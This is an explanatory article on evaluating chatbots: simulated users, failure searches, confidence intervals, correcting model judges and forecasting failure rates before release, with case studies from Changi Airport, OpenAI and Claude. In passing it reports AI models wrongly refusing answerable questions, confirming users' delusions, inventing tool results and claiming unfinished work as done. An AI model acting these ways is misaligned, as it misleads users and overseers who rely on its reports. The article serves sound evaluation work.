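The tester begins with a persona and a goal. For the cooking chatbot, she might describe a tired parent who writes short messages and wants to know whether to cook the chicken in the fridge. She lists facts the parent knows, such as that the chicken is raw and has been there since Monday, and marks which ones the simulator should reveal only if the chatbot asks. The simulator starts the conversation and responds to each reply until it reaches its goal, gives up or runs out of turns. A judge then reads the conversation along with the hidden facts. If the chatbot can use tools, such as a booking system, the tester has to simulate those too.

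Changi Airport in Singapore tested its chatbot AskMax with simulated conversations in the AI Verify pilot. AskMax uses a store of airport information to answer questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the testing firm Guardrails AI generated about 100 multi-turn conversations for each topic. The firm wrote personas with help from the airport's business staff and ran the conversations on a copy of the live system.

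Three automated judges checked every reply. One looked for invented facts by splitting the reply into claims and searching the airport's information for support for each. Another looked for toxic language, and the third looked for refusals to answer questions when AskMax had enough information to do so. Guardrails AI adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until they matched the airport's criteria, and people then checked a sample covering all the topics. The results led the team to change its priorities halfway through. The AI Verify Foundation says golden datasets and red-teaming datasets cover only a narrow part of what users do, and that the team needed conversations that looked normal but still strained the system.

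The case study gives no failure rates, so it is better evidence that the method is practical than that it works well. A failure that occurs in 1% of conversations on a topic has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. Guardrails AI used the airport's information both to generate the conversations and to check the answers. If that information had the wrong closing time for a shop, the judge would have approved the wrong answer. The conversations may also have left out travellers' questions on subjects the information didn't cover. The foundation describes the conversations as "replayed", so it is unclear whether the simulated traveller reacted to AskMax's replies or followed a script, which would leave them unable to answer if the chatbot asked which terminal they were in.

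The measure for wrong refusals is also easy to misread. The web edition of the pilot report, the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, defines it as the percentage of refused requests that AskMax should have answered. Suppose a chatbot should answer 950 of the 1,000 requests it receives, and it refuses 20, 10 of them wrongly. It scores 50% on this measure, although it wrongly refused only about 1% of the requests it should have answered.

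### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often begin with a vague request and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to measure how much this matters. The researchers took complete requests from existing benchmarks for six kinds of task, including programming and database queries, and split each into small pieces of information. The first piece gives the general aim. The simulator then reveals at most one more piece per turn, choosing whichever fits best and rewording it to suit the conversation.

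One example is a math problem about a boy preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the problem is split across several messages, the melting may come up last, and a model that has already answered "three hours" then has to correct its answer.

Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they received the whole request at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Elsewhere in the paper, Laban and colleagues give the drop as 35% or 39%, perhaps because they averaged it differently, so its direction is more certain than its exact size. To check whether rewording the request caused the drop, they also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. If a model does well with the list but badly in conversation, the problem is the gradual arrival of information.

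The researchers separated two possible causes of the drop. *Aptitude* is how well a model does in its best conversations about a task, and *unreliability* is the gap between its best and worst ones. In the split conversations, aptitude fell slightly and unreliability rose sharply. The models could usually still do the tasks, but their success varied much more between conversations. They tended to guess missing details early, propose a full solution too soon and then stick to it. One run per task would have measured this variation poorly, which is one reason the researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

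Mistakes by the simulator explain little of the drop. When people checked several hundred conversations, they found simulation errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%. However, Laban and colleagues say that their conversations don't represent real ones. They think the drop with real users is probably larger, because their simulated user always eventually supplies everything the model needs and never wanders off the subject.

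That is plausible for a single conversation that unfolds this way, but many real requests are complete from the start. If a fifth of requests arrived in pieces, overall success would be 85% on the researchers' figures, only five points below the score for complete requests. The researchers tested the leading models of spring 2025, and newer ones may recover better.

### How simulated users differ from people

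Laban and colleagues had to force their simulator to hold information back, since simulators otherwise tend to give it freely. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people and found the simulated ones too wordy and uniformly polite. One simulator, UserLM-8b, included nearly twice as many identifier-like details per turn as people did. Simulated customers were also less accusatory when things went wrong and switched to a new approach more often.

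These habits make the chatbot's job easier because it doesn't have to interpret an impatient half-sentence or ask for an order number the customer forgot to mention. When a simulator writes "I have raw chicken thighs that have been in the fridge since Monday", it removes the ambiguity that caused the original failure.

A tester can instruct the simulator to be terse, forgetful or annoyed, but needs to know how terse and how often. The company can get these details from real conversations if it has them, but before launch it usually has to guess. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that there were still few direct comparisons between simulated and human users.

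### Giving the task to people

Testers can instead recruit people and give them a realistic task, as NIST did in its field testing. The tester describes a situation and leaves the wording to the participant. Telling participants to "ask how long raw chicken keeps" gives them the word "raw", which real users leave out. It is better to tell them that they bought chicken thighs on Monday, that it is now Thursday, and that they must decide whether to cook them. The participant's decision is the result that matters, because a good reply doesn't help someone who misreads it.

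It also helps to give the full brief directly to the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot alone gives the right advice in 95 of 100 cases, but participants using it make the right decision in only 70. Most of the wrong decisions then come from the conversation, because people leave out facts, misunderstand the reply or ignore it. Adding a third group that works without the chatbot shows whether the chatbot helps. If 72 of 100 people in that group decide correctly, the chatbot has made no useful difference, even though its advice was right 95% of the time when it was tested alone.

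Simulated users can hide many of the failures that people run into. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested customer-service agents, which are chatbots that carry out tasks for the user. The agents failed 36.4% of the time with people and 22.2% of the time with the simulator that produced the fewest failures. A company that relied on that simulator would have measured about 39% fewer failures than people ran into.

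Study participants also differ from ordinary users because they are acting out someone else's problem. If they make the wrong choice about whether chicken is safe to eat, nobody gets ill. They may read replies more carefully than a tired parent would, or less carefully because they want to finish and get paid. Testing with people is also slow. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of conversations, a tester needs about 300 sessions, or 100 hours of participants' time at 20 minutes each. Simulators are more practical for trying many situations, and a smaller study with people can show how far to trust the simulators.

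### Searching among plausible questions

Automated red teaming uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next ones. Testers can use the same kind of search to look for everyday failures if they restrict it to questions that people might really ask. Without that restriction, the search usually drifts towards strange inputs, because those are often the easiest way to make a model fail.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a restricted search for failures in assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. In each round, a planning model reviews the results so far and chooses ten strategies. Each strategy names a mental task that a question should require, such as remembering who made a proposal or putting events in order. The planning model works without the transcript. A second model uses the transcript to turn each strategy into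 a question that someone at the meeting might ask. The assistant answers, and a judge scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure. The judge isn't given the reason for choosing the question, so that reason can't bias the scores. The search runs for up to 20 rounds, or 200 questions per transcript.

The planner has to balance tasks that have already produced failures against those it has hardly tried. To help it, the system gives each task a score:

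score = r + √(ln N / k)

Here r is the share of the task's questions that failed, with near-misses counting as half, N is the total number of questions so far, and k is the number that tested this task. After 100 questions, a task with 5 clear failures and no near-misses in 25 tries scores 0.20 + 0.43 = 0.63. A task with no failures or near-misses in three tries scores 1.24, because three tries give little evidence. But the system marks a task as dead after four tries without a failure. If the assistant fails 10% of such questions, four tries will show no failure 66% of the time, so the search could drop a fairly common problem.

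In a comparison on five transcripts, 7.1% of the full search's questions exposed failures. When the researchers replaced the planner's choices with random ones, the share fell to 2.9%. Writing all 200 questions at once, without feedback, gave 4.5%. Removing the scores from the formula lowered the share only to 6.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so most of the benefit came from the planner.

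Khairy and colleagues then ran the full search on 20 transcripts with three OpenAI models. It found failures in 5.2% of questions for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The most common failure, at 27.3% of the total, was turning a vague remark into a definite claim. Invented tasks, which nobody had agreed to do, made up about 16% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures, compared with 8% for GPT-4.1 and 10% for GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-5.2-chat failed less often overall, so it did not invent tasks more often per question than the other two. Someone who had missed the meeting would have trouble spotting an invented task. Parliamentary sessions produced the fewest failures, but those failures were more often severe.

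The judge's mistakes affect these figures. On 90 test answers, about 85% of those it flagged were real failures, and it caught about 81% of all the failures. Because the researchers had deliberately damaged many of those answers, false alarms may have made up a larger share of the flags in the search itself.

### How to keep the search plausible

Khairy and colleagues used a model to filter out unrealistic questions before the assistant saw them. The model checked that each question concerned the content of the meeting, could be answered from the transcript, asked for facts rather than opinions or speculation, and sounded natural rather than like an exam question. A question that failed got one replacement. The filter removes obviously artificial questions but does not account for how likely people would be to ask the remaining ones. The same model wrote and filtered the questions, and the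 researchers do not report having people check whether they sounded natural.

Another option is to make plausibility part of what the search tries to maximise:

objective = f(x) + λ × log₁₀ p(x)

Here f(x) is the chance that input x causes a failure, and p(x) is an estimate of how likely a user is to send it. The tester chooses λ, which sets how heavily the search penalises unlikely inputs. Suppose question A causes a failure half the time but has a one-in-a-billion chance of being sent, while question B causes a failure 10% of the time and has a one-in-a-million chance. With λ at 0.1, A ranks higher, scoring −0.4 to B's −0.5. With λ at 0.2, A scores −1.3 and B −1.1, so B ranks higher, and B would cause 200 times as many failures among users.

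The difficulty is estimating p(x). A language model can calculate how probable a text is, but that is only a rough substitute for how often users send it. Longer messages get lower probabilities because they contain more words, and a model trained largely on edited text may assign a higher probability to a tidy question than to "chicken monday ok??". A tester could improve the estimate by training the model on real user messages, but a new chatbot has none yet.

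### Why these counts are not failure rates

In the meeting-assistant study, either 7.1% or 2.9% of questions about the same five transcripts failed, depending on how the researchers chose the questions. Neither figure is the failure rate for people who use the assistant at work, because even the random version picked among kinds of question without regard to how often people ask them.

All four methods can estimate how likely the chatbot is to fail on a particular kind of input, but not how much of the traffic that kind makes up. A company can still compare two versions of its chatbot on the same created inputs and add any failures it finds to its golden dataset. Once the chatbot is public, the company can search the logs for messages like the ones that failed. If similar messages turn up every day, the failure is realistic and the company can start counting how often it occurs. If none turn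 up in 100,000 conversations, users probably send that kind of message very rarely.

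## Turning labelled conversations into a failure rate

Once reviewers have labelled a set of conversations, the company can estimate how often its users encounter a given failure. The share of failures in the set gives a first estimate, but it may be far from the true rate by chance. It can also be badly wrong if the reviewers read some kinds of conversation more than others, or if the judge makes mistakes.

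### Intervals and the rule of three

The cooking company's food-safety specialist reads 500 conversations drawn uniformly at random and finds four with dangerous storage advice. She estimates the failure rate at 4/500, or 0.8%. Another 500 conversations would probably give a different estimate, so she adds a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples.

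The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed proportion and n is the number of conversations. For four failures in 500, it runs from 0.02% to 1.58%. This formula works badly for rare failures because it assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the true rate. For no failures in 500, it gives 0% to 0%, even though 500 clean conversations can't prove that the failure never happens.

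The Wilson interval contains every true rate from which the observed result would lie less than 1.96 standard errors away:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here it runs from 0.31% to 2.04%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. Its lower limit, 0.22%, is the failure rate at which four or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit, 2.04%, is the rate at which four or fewer would. The exact interval is slightly wider than it needs to be, but either is a sound choice for rare failures.

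If a sample of n conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". If the true rate is r, the chance that all n conversations are clean is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper limit is therefore 0.6% for 500 clean conversations and 0.003% for 100,000. A company with 50,000 conversations a day could read 500 without finding a failure and still have up to 300 failures a day.

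Sheahan and Carroll report that their sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations had a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a failure with a true rate of about 0.003%. They say they could estimate rates as low as 0.001%, which corresponds to a single failure in the sample. That claim is generous, because the exact 95% confidence interval around one failure in 100,000 runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000.

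For rare failures, the precision of the estimated rate depends more on the number of failures found than on the number of conversations read. With k failures, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, or about half the estimate with four failures and a tenth with 100. If a failure affects one conversation in 1,000, finding 100 cases means labelling about 100,000 conversations. Few companies can pay people to do that, so most look for failures where they expect them or have a model do the labelling.

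### Weighting a targeted sample

Say that a warning signal flags 2% of the cooking chatbot's conversations. Reviewers read 500 random flagged conversations and 1,500 random unflagged ones.

| Group | Share of traffic | Conversations read | Failures found | Failure rate in group | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.200 points |
| Unflagged | 98% | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.196 points |

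Pooling the flagged and unflagged groups gives 53 failures in 2,000 conversations, or 2.65%. This is nearly seven times too high, because flagged conversations make up 25% of the sample but only 2% of the traffic. Multiplying each group's failure rate by its share of traffic and adding the results gives about 0.40%. By this estimate, nearly half of all failures in the traffic are in unflagged conversations, although reviewers found only three such failures in the sample.

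The standard error follows from the same weights. With W for a group's share of traffic, f for its failure rate and n for the number read,

standard error = √(W₁² × f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + W₂² × f₂(1 − f₂)/n₂)

The standard error is about 0.12 percentage points, and the unflagged group accounts for about 95% of the variance. Each failure that reviewers find in that group adds 0.065 points to the estimated overall rate. If they had found one instead of three, the estimate would have been 0.27%, and if they had found six, it would have been 0.59%.

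The estimate rests on so few failures that an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side is again misleading. It runs from 0.17% to 0.62%, and the lower end is less than the flagged group alone contributes. The exact interval for three failures in 1,500 unflagged conversations is 0.04% to 0.58%. Weighting that interval by the unflagged share of conversations and holding the flagged rate at 10% gives an overall range of about 0.24% to 0.77%.

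Reading flagged conversations helped the reviewers find failures much more than it helped them measure the failure rate. In 2,000 conversations drawn from all traffic, they would have expected to find about eight failures instead of 53, but the standard error would have been only slightly larger, at 0.14 percentage points. Even the best possible split, about 240 flagged and 1,760 unflagged conversations, would have lowered the standard error only to 0.11. To measure the rate more precisely, they need to read many more unflagged conversations.

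### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A model can label a million conversations, but it will miss some failures and raise false alarms about some good replies. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. The observed rate mixes real failures with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

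Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

If a judge flags 1% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, the corrected failure rate is 0.5/79.5, or about 0.63%. In 100,000 conversations, about 629 would be real failures, and the judge would flag about 503 of them. It would also flag about 497 of the 99,371 acceptable conversations, so almost half of its flags would be false alarms.

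If the specificity is half a percentage point lower, at 99%, false alarms alone would produce a 1% flag rate, and the corrected rate would be zero. A corrected rate of zero means that flags are no more common than false alarms would be, so the chatbot may still fail sometimes. If the specificity is below 99%, the formula gives a negative number, which Lee and colleagues would set to zero.

In practice, the company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of conversations that both people and the judge have labelled. This adds uncertainty of its own. Writing p for the observed rate, r for the corrected rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the standard error that Lee and colleagues derive is

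√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s + c − 1)

Here n is the number of conversations with only the judge's label, m₀ is the number of acceptable conversations in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of failures in it. If n is 100,000 and the calibration set has 200 acceptable conversations and 100 failures, the standard error is 0.63 points, as large as the estimate. Labelling more conversations with the judge would hardly reduce the error. Increasing the number of acceptable conversations in the calibration set to 10,000 would reduce it to 0.10 points.

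When a failure is rare, most of the human checking should go to acceptable conversations, because even a tiny false-alarm rate applies to nearly all of the traffic. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten conversations of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

The failures in the calibration set are harder to collect. If the company takes them from conversations that the judge flagged, the judge's sensitivity will look like 100%, because every failure in the set is one it detected. People have to find them some other way, such as by reading random conversations or following up complaints. Complaints can also make the sensitivity look too high, because failures that users notice may be easier for the judge to detect.

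### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

If people are already labelling a random sample of conversations, the company could estimate the failure rate from their labels and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues compared this option with their own method for seven model judges, using visitors' votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. With the same number of human labels, using those labels alone gave a more precise estimate for all seven judges. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough as a judge to make their method more precise.

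*Prediction-powered inference* uses both kinds of label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's rate in a large set and subtract the judge's average error, which they measure in a small random set that people have also labelled:

estimate = judge's rate in the large set − (judge's rate in the small set − human rate in the small set)

For instance, suppose the judge flags 1.0% of 100,000 conversations. In a separate random sample of 2,000, it flags 26 (1.3%), while people find 12 failures (0.6%). The judge's rate is 0.7 points too high in the small sample, so the estimate for the large set is 1.0% − 0.7% = 0.3%. This is lower than the 0.6% people found because the judge flagged a larger share of the small sample than of the large set, which suggests that the small sample happened to contain an unusual number of bad conversations.

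The method takes that suggestion at full strength even when the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that depends on how well the judge's labels track the human ones:

estimate = human rate in the small set + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the small set)

A λ of 0 removes the judge's influence, and a λ of 1 gives the original estimate. In the example, a λ of 0.5 gives 0.45%.

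Prediction-powered inference doesn't need an accurate judge to avoid bias. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions leave the estimate valid but don't make it more precise. But the judge must be independent of the human labels used to correct it. If the company rewrote the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched those 2,000 labels, the judge would be more accurate on the labelled conversations than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

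*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in theory and in simulations. The tuned version, PPI++, typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the original. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, the sensitivity and specificity correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. But the true rates in these simulations ran from 10% to 90%, far above the rates of most kinds of dangerous failure.

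The figures below apply the formulas to the earlier judge, which has 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, with a true failure rate of 0.63%. They assume that a million conversations have model labels and that a random 10,000 of them also have human labels.

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.079 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.098 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.079 |
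| PPI++ | 0.061 |

Adding a million model labels doesn't make the original method's estimate more precise, because the judge's false alarms are almost as common as the failures. PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as about 16,500 human labels would, which usefully reduces the human reading needed but doesn't replace it. Both formulas also assume a large sample. A random 100 conversations has a 53% chance of containing no failures, which would leave either method with little information for estimating the rate.

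### When human labels come from somewhere else

Human labels are expensive, so a company will want to reuse them. Whether it can depends on what has changed since people made them.

Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference gives a wrong estimate if the failure rate in the human-labelled set differs from the rate in current traffic. If the company measures its judge's average error on a set of difficult conversations with a 5% failure rate, the judge flags about 4.5% of them, so it seems to undercount failures slightly. In current traffic, where the true rate is 0.63%, the judge flags 1%, which is an overcount. Adding the 0.5-point shortfall from the difficult set to that 1% gives about 1.5%, more than twice the true rate. The sensitivity and specificity formula still gives 0.63%, provided the judge flags the same share of failures and the same share of acceptable replies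 in both sets.

That condition can easily fail when the replies come from a different model. For example, a new version of the chatbot might have the same true failure rate but write longer replies, which raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.8%. The judge would then flag 1.3% of conversations. If the company corrected this figure with the specificity it measured for the old version, it would estimate that the new one fails in 1.0% of conversations instead of 0.63%, and might wrongly reject it.

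*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger error of this kind with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The model judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same calibration for both models put it 33 points behind. Both intervals excluded the true difference. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model got the direction right, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true difference.

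The error may be a different size in chatbot logs, because these models are small and the questions come from exams. The mechanism probably still applies, since nothing in it is specific to biology. The safest course is to have people label a fresh random sample for each version.

Fiedler also gives a checklist for reporting results from model judges. Researchers should state whether they corrected the judge's raw rate and, if so, by what method and with how many human labels. They should treat scoring one model and comparing two as separate problems, and state whether the models shared a calibration set. They should report intervals and the sources of random variation these include, along with the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). For a comparison, they should also report the difference in J between the models. If these numbers look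 bad, researchers should make a weaker claim instead of switching to whichever method gives the result they like best.

For rare failures, J is less informative than specificity alone. The judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a J of 0.79, well above the highest value that Fiedler measured in the biology and maths tests. But when it flags 1% of conversations, every flag could be a false positive.

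### Several conversations from one user, and traffic that changes

All the intervals so far treat each conversation as an independent draw, but conversations by the same person often resemble each other. Someone who always leaves out whether the meat is raw may get the same bad answer ten times, and the company learns less from those ten failures than it would from ten failures involving different people.

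A common adjustment for this is the *design effect*, the factor by which the repetition inflates the variance. For equal numbers of conversations per user,

design effect = 1 + (conversations per user − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between conversations by the same user. If a sample has 2,000 conversations from 200 users, ten each, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The sample is then worth about 710 independent conversations, and the standard error is about 1.7 times as large as the simple formula gives. The rule of three suffers as well. With no failures in the 2,000 conversations, the upper limit is 0.15% if conversations are independent. If each user either always meets the failure or never does, the sample contains only 200 separate pieces of evidence, and the limit is 1.5%.

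A company that doesn't know ρ can use the bootstrap. Fiedler recommends applying it to whatever unit the sample is built from, which here is the user. A program draws 200 users at random from the 200 in the sample, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each user's conversations. It calculates the failure rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This doesn't work when the sample has no failures, because every repetition then gives zero.

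A sample also describes only the period it comes from. If the company finds 20 failures in 10,000 conversations in March and 30 in another 10,000 in June, the measured rate rises by half, but chance could easily explain the difference of 0.10 percentage points, which has a standard error of 0.07. If the rise is real, the users, their questions, the chatbot or the judge may have changed. Having the current judge relabel the March sample removes the effect of any change in the judge. Reweighting June's conversations to March's mix of topics shows how much of the rise comes from people asking about different topics.

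*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, found that among conversations with user feedback, signs that Claude might be undermining users' judgement became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute it to them, since the people who leave feedback may also have changed. Conversations with these signs also received a thumbs-up more often than average, so conversations with feedback are a poor substitute for a random sample.

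### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how often people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT and reports changes in how well it responds. The table lists the main figures. The last column subtracts the published shares of good replies from 100%.

| Concern | Users in a week | Messages | Estimated fall in undesired replies in production | Undesired replies in hard tests, previous and new GPT-5 |
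|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 73% and 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 23% and 9% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% and 3% |

The percentages of users and messages describe the state of the user, not the quality of the reply, so a message that mentions suicide counts even if ChatGPT answers it perfectly. The table therefore contains no failure rate for production traffic. OpenAI doesn't publish the starting point for the 65% fall, which could mean that undesired replies went from 10% of these conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

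Multiplying the 0.05% of messages about suicide by the 9% rate of undesired replies in the tests wouldn't give the failure rate in production. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The relative change in the tests also differed from the change in production. For psychosis and mania, undesired replies fell by 89% in the tests, compared with 65% in production for mental health conversations. For suicide and self-harm, the falls were much closer, at 61% in the tests and 65% in production.

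The figures for users are higher than those for messages because one relevant message is enough to count a user for the whole week. OpenAI's usage figures from the summer of 2025 imply roughly 26 to 30 messages a week per user. At that rate, the figures for psychosis and mania imply about four relevant messages a week per affected user, though OpenAI rounded them so heavily that the number could be anywhere from two to seven. The same calculation is unreliable for suicide because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

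At rates this low, even rare false alarms can distort the estimate. If a judge wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, the measured rate will be 0.01% even when no user shows signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, compares it to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. It expects that its estimates may change materially, but it doesn't publish the judge's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the estimates. The figures are better read as order-of-magnitude estimates than as precise measurements.

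People don't fully agree on what counts as a failure. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. A judge can't be much more accurate than the labels that define a right answer, so some of the measured failures will depend on which clinician labelled the replies.

### The rates in Claude conversations

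*Who's in Charge?* gives absolute rates, with Wilson intervals, for 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It reports user vulnerability, potential for harm, and actualized harm separately. About one conversation in 300 showed severe user vulnerability. In 0.076%, there was severe potential for Claude to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Harm counted as "actualized" when the conversation contained evidence that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Actualized distortion of beliefs occurred in 0.048% of conversations, and actualized distortion of actions in 0.018%.

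The sample is so large that chance adds little error to the 0.048% rate, whose 95% interval runs from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, which could matter much more. A smaller model first screened out conversations that looked irrelevant, and in a test it kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of any kind. If it also screened out a tenth of the actualized cases, the true rate would be about 0.053%, just above the published interval.

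False alarms would make the rates too high. The main judge's severity ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but a judge can meet that standard while often rating moderate cases as severe. If the main judge wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion potential. The agreement with human ratings is some reassurance, but correcting the 0.076% rate would require knowing the judge's specificity at the severe level.

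Correcting for the judge's errors cannot account for harm that users never mentioned in the conversation, so the researchers think the actualized rates are probably lower bounds.

The researchers also apply their rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and estimate that 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential. This assumes that people would use it as they use Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion the study tracked. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle did. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for personal advice would probably have a higher overall rate, even if it behaved like Claude on every topic.

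### Questions that someone chose

Some published percentages are based on questions chosen by researchers rather than on user traffic. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, for example, chose the questions for their study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. As with a benchmark, the percentage of bad answers applies only to those questions, and a confidence interval around it doesn't account for any difference between them and what users ask.

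Multiplying the percentage by the share of chatbot traffic that concerns news would give a failure rate only if the chosen questions were about as difficult as users' own. Someone could check this by having the same judges grade answers to a random sample of users' news questions and comparing the results.

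## Replaying real conversations through a new model before release

Logs only contain conversations with a new version after its release, so some users will have received dangerous advice before the cooking company can measure how often the new version gives it. But the company already has last month's conversations with the old version, and people will probably ask the new one similar questions. In *deployment simulation*, a developer gives past conversations to an unreleased model and measures the failures in its new responses.

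OpenAI published the method in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how it works and compares its forecasts with ChatGPT's later behavior. The method grew out of "production evaluations" that three of the researchers presented in December 2025.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The cooking company would begin by drawing user messages uniformly at random from its recent logs. For each message, it would keep the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message. If a prefix ends with "how long is chicken ok for", the new version would answer that question without being given the old version's answer to it. The company would run the new version under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.

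A model then searches the new responses for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet. It might find that the new version claims to have tasted the recipes it recommends, and the company would then add this to its list. Next, the company freezes the judge's instructions for every failure on the list and has the judge label the responses. If 40 of 100,000 responses contain dangerous storage advice, the forecast is 0.04% of turns, and the company can use that figure to decide whether to release the new version. If the company releases it, it later runs the same judge on real conversations with the new version and compares the observed rate with the forecast.

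Freezing the judge stops the company from changing the standard once it has seen the results, but the judge's mistakes then affect both the forecast and the later measurement. If the judge always misses half of the dangerous answers, the two rates can agree perfectly while both are half the true rate. A good match shows that the company can predict what its judge will flag, so it still has to check the judge against human labels.

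Each replay stops after one response. If the new version asks whether the chicken is raw, the replay doesn't show how it would have used the answer. The earlier replies in the prefix also come from the old version, so the new one may have to continue a conversation it would have handled differently from the start. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates didn't improve meaningfully.

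### The test on ChatGPT

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others, so the results don't cover questions about an uploaded letter or photo.

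For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved unsafe or forbidden content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last response in each conversation.

The list did not include ordinary mistakes. A response counts as a "fabricated fact" only if the chain of thought indicates that the claim is untrue, so a wrong answer about raw chicken would not count if the model's reasoning treated it as correct. The method could also measure ordinary mistakes if it used a judge that can detect them.

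Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first assumes that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a test set of production prompts that OpenAI chose because they had caused failures. OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Nine of the forbidden-content categories have a comparable Challenging Prompts set.

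Models fail on these prompts far more often than in ordinary traffic, so the researchers had to convert the test results into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

The line can easily be wrong because only three points determine α and β. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 11.4.

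### Predicting the direction of change

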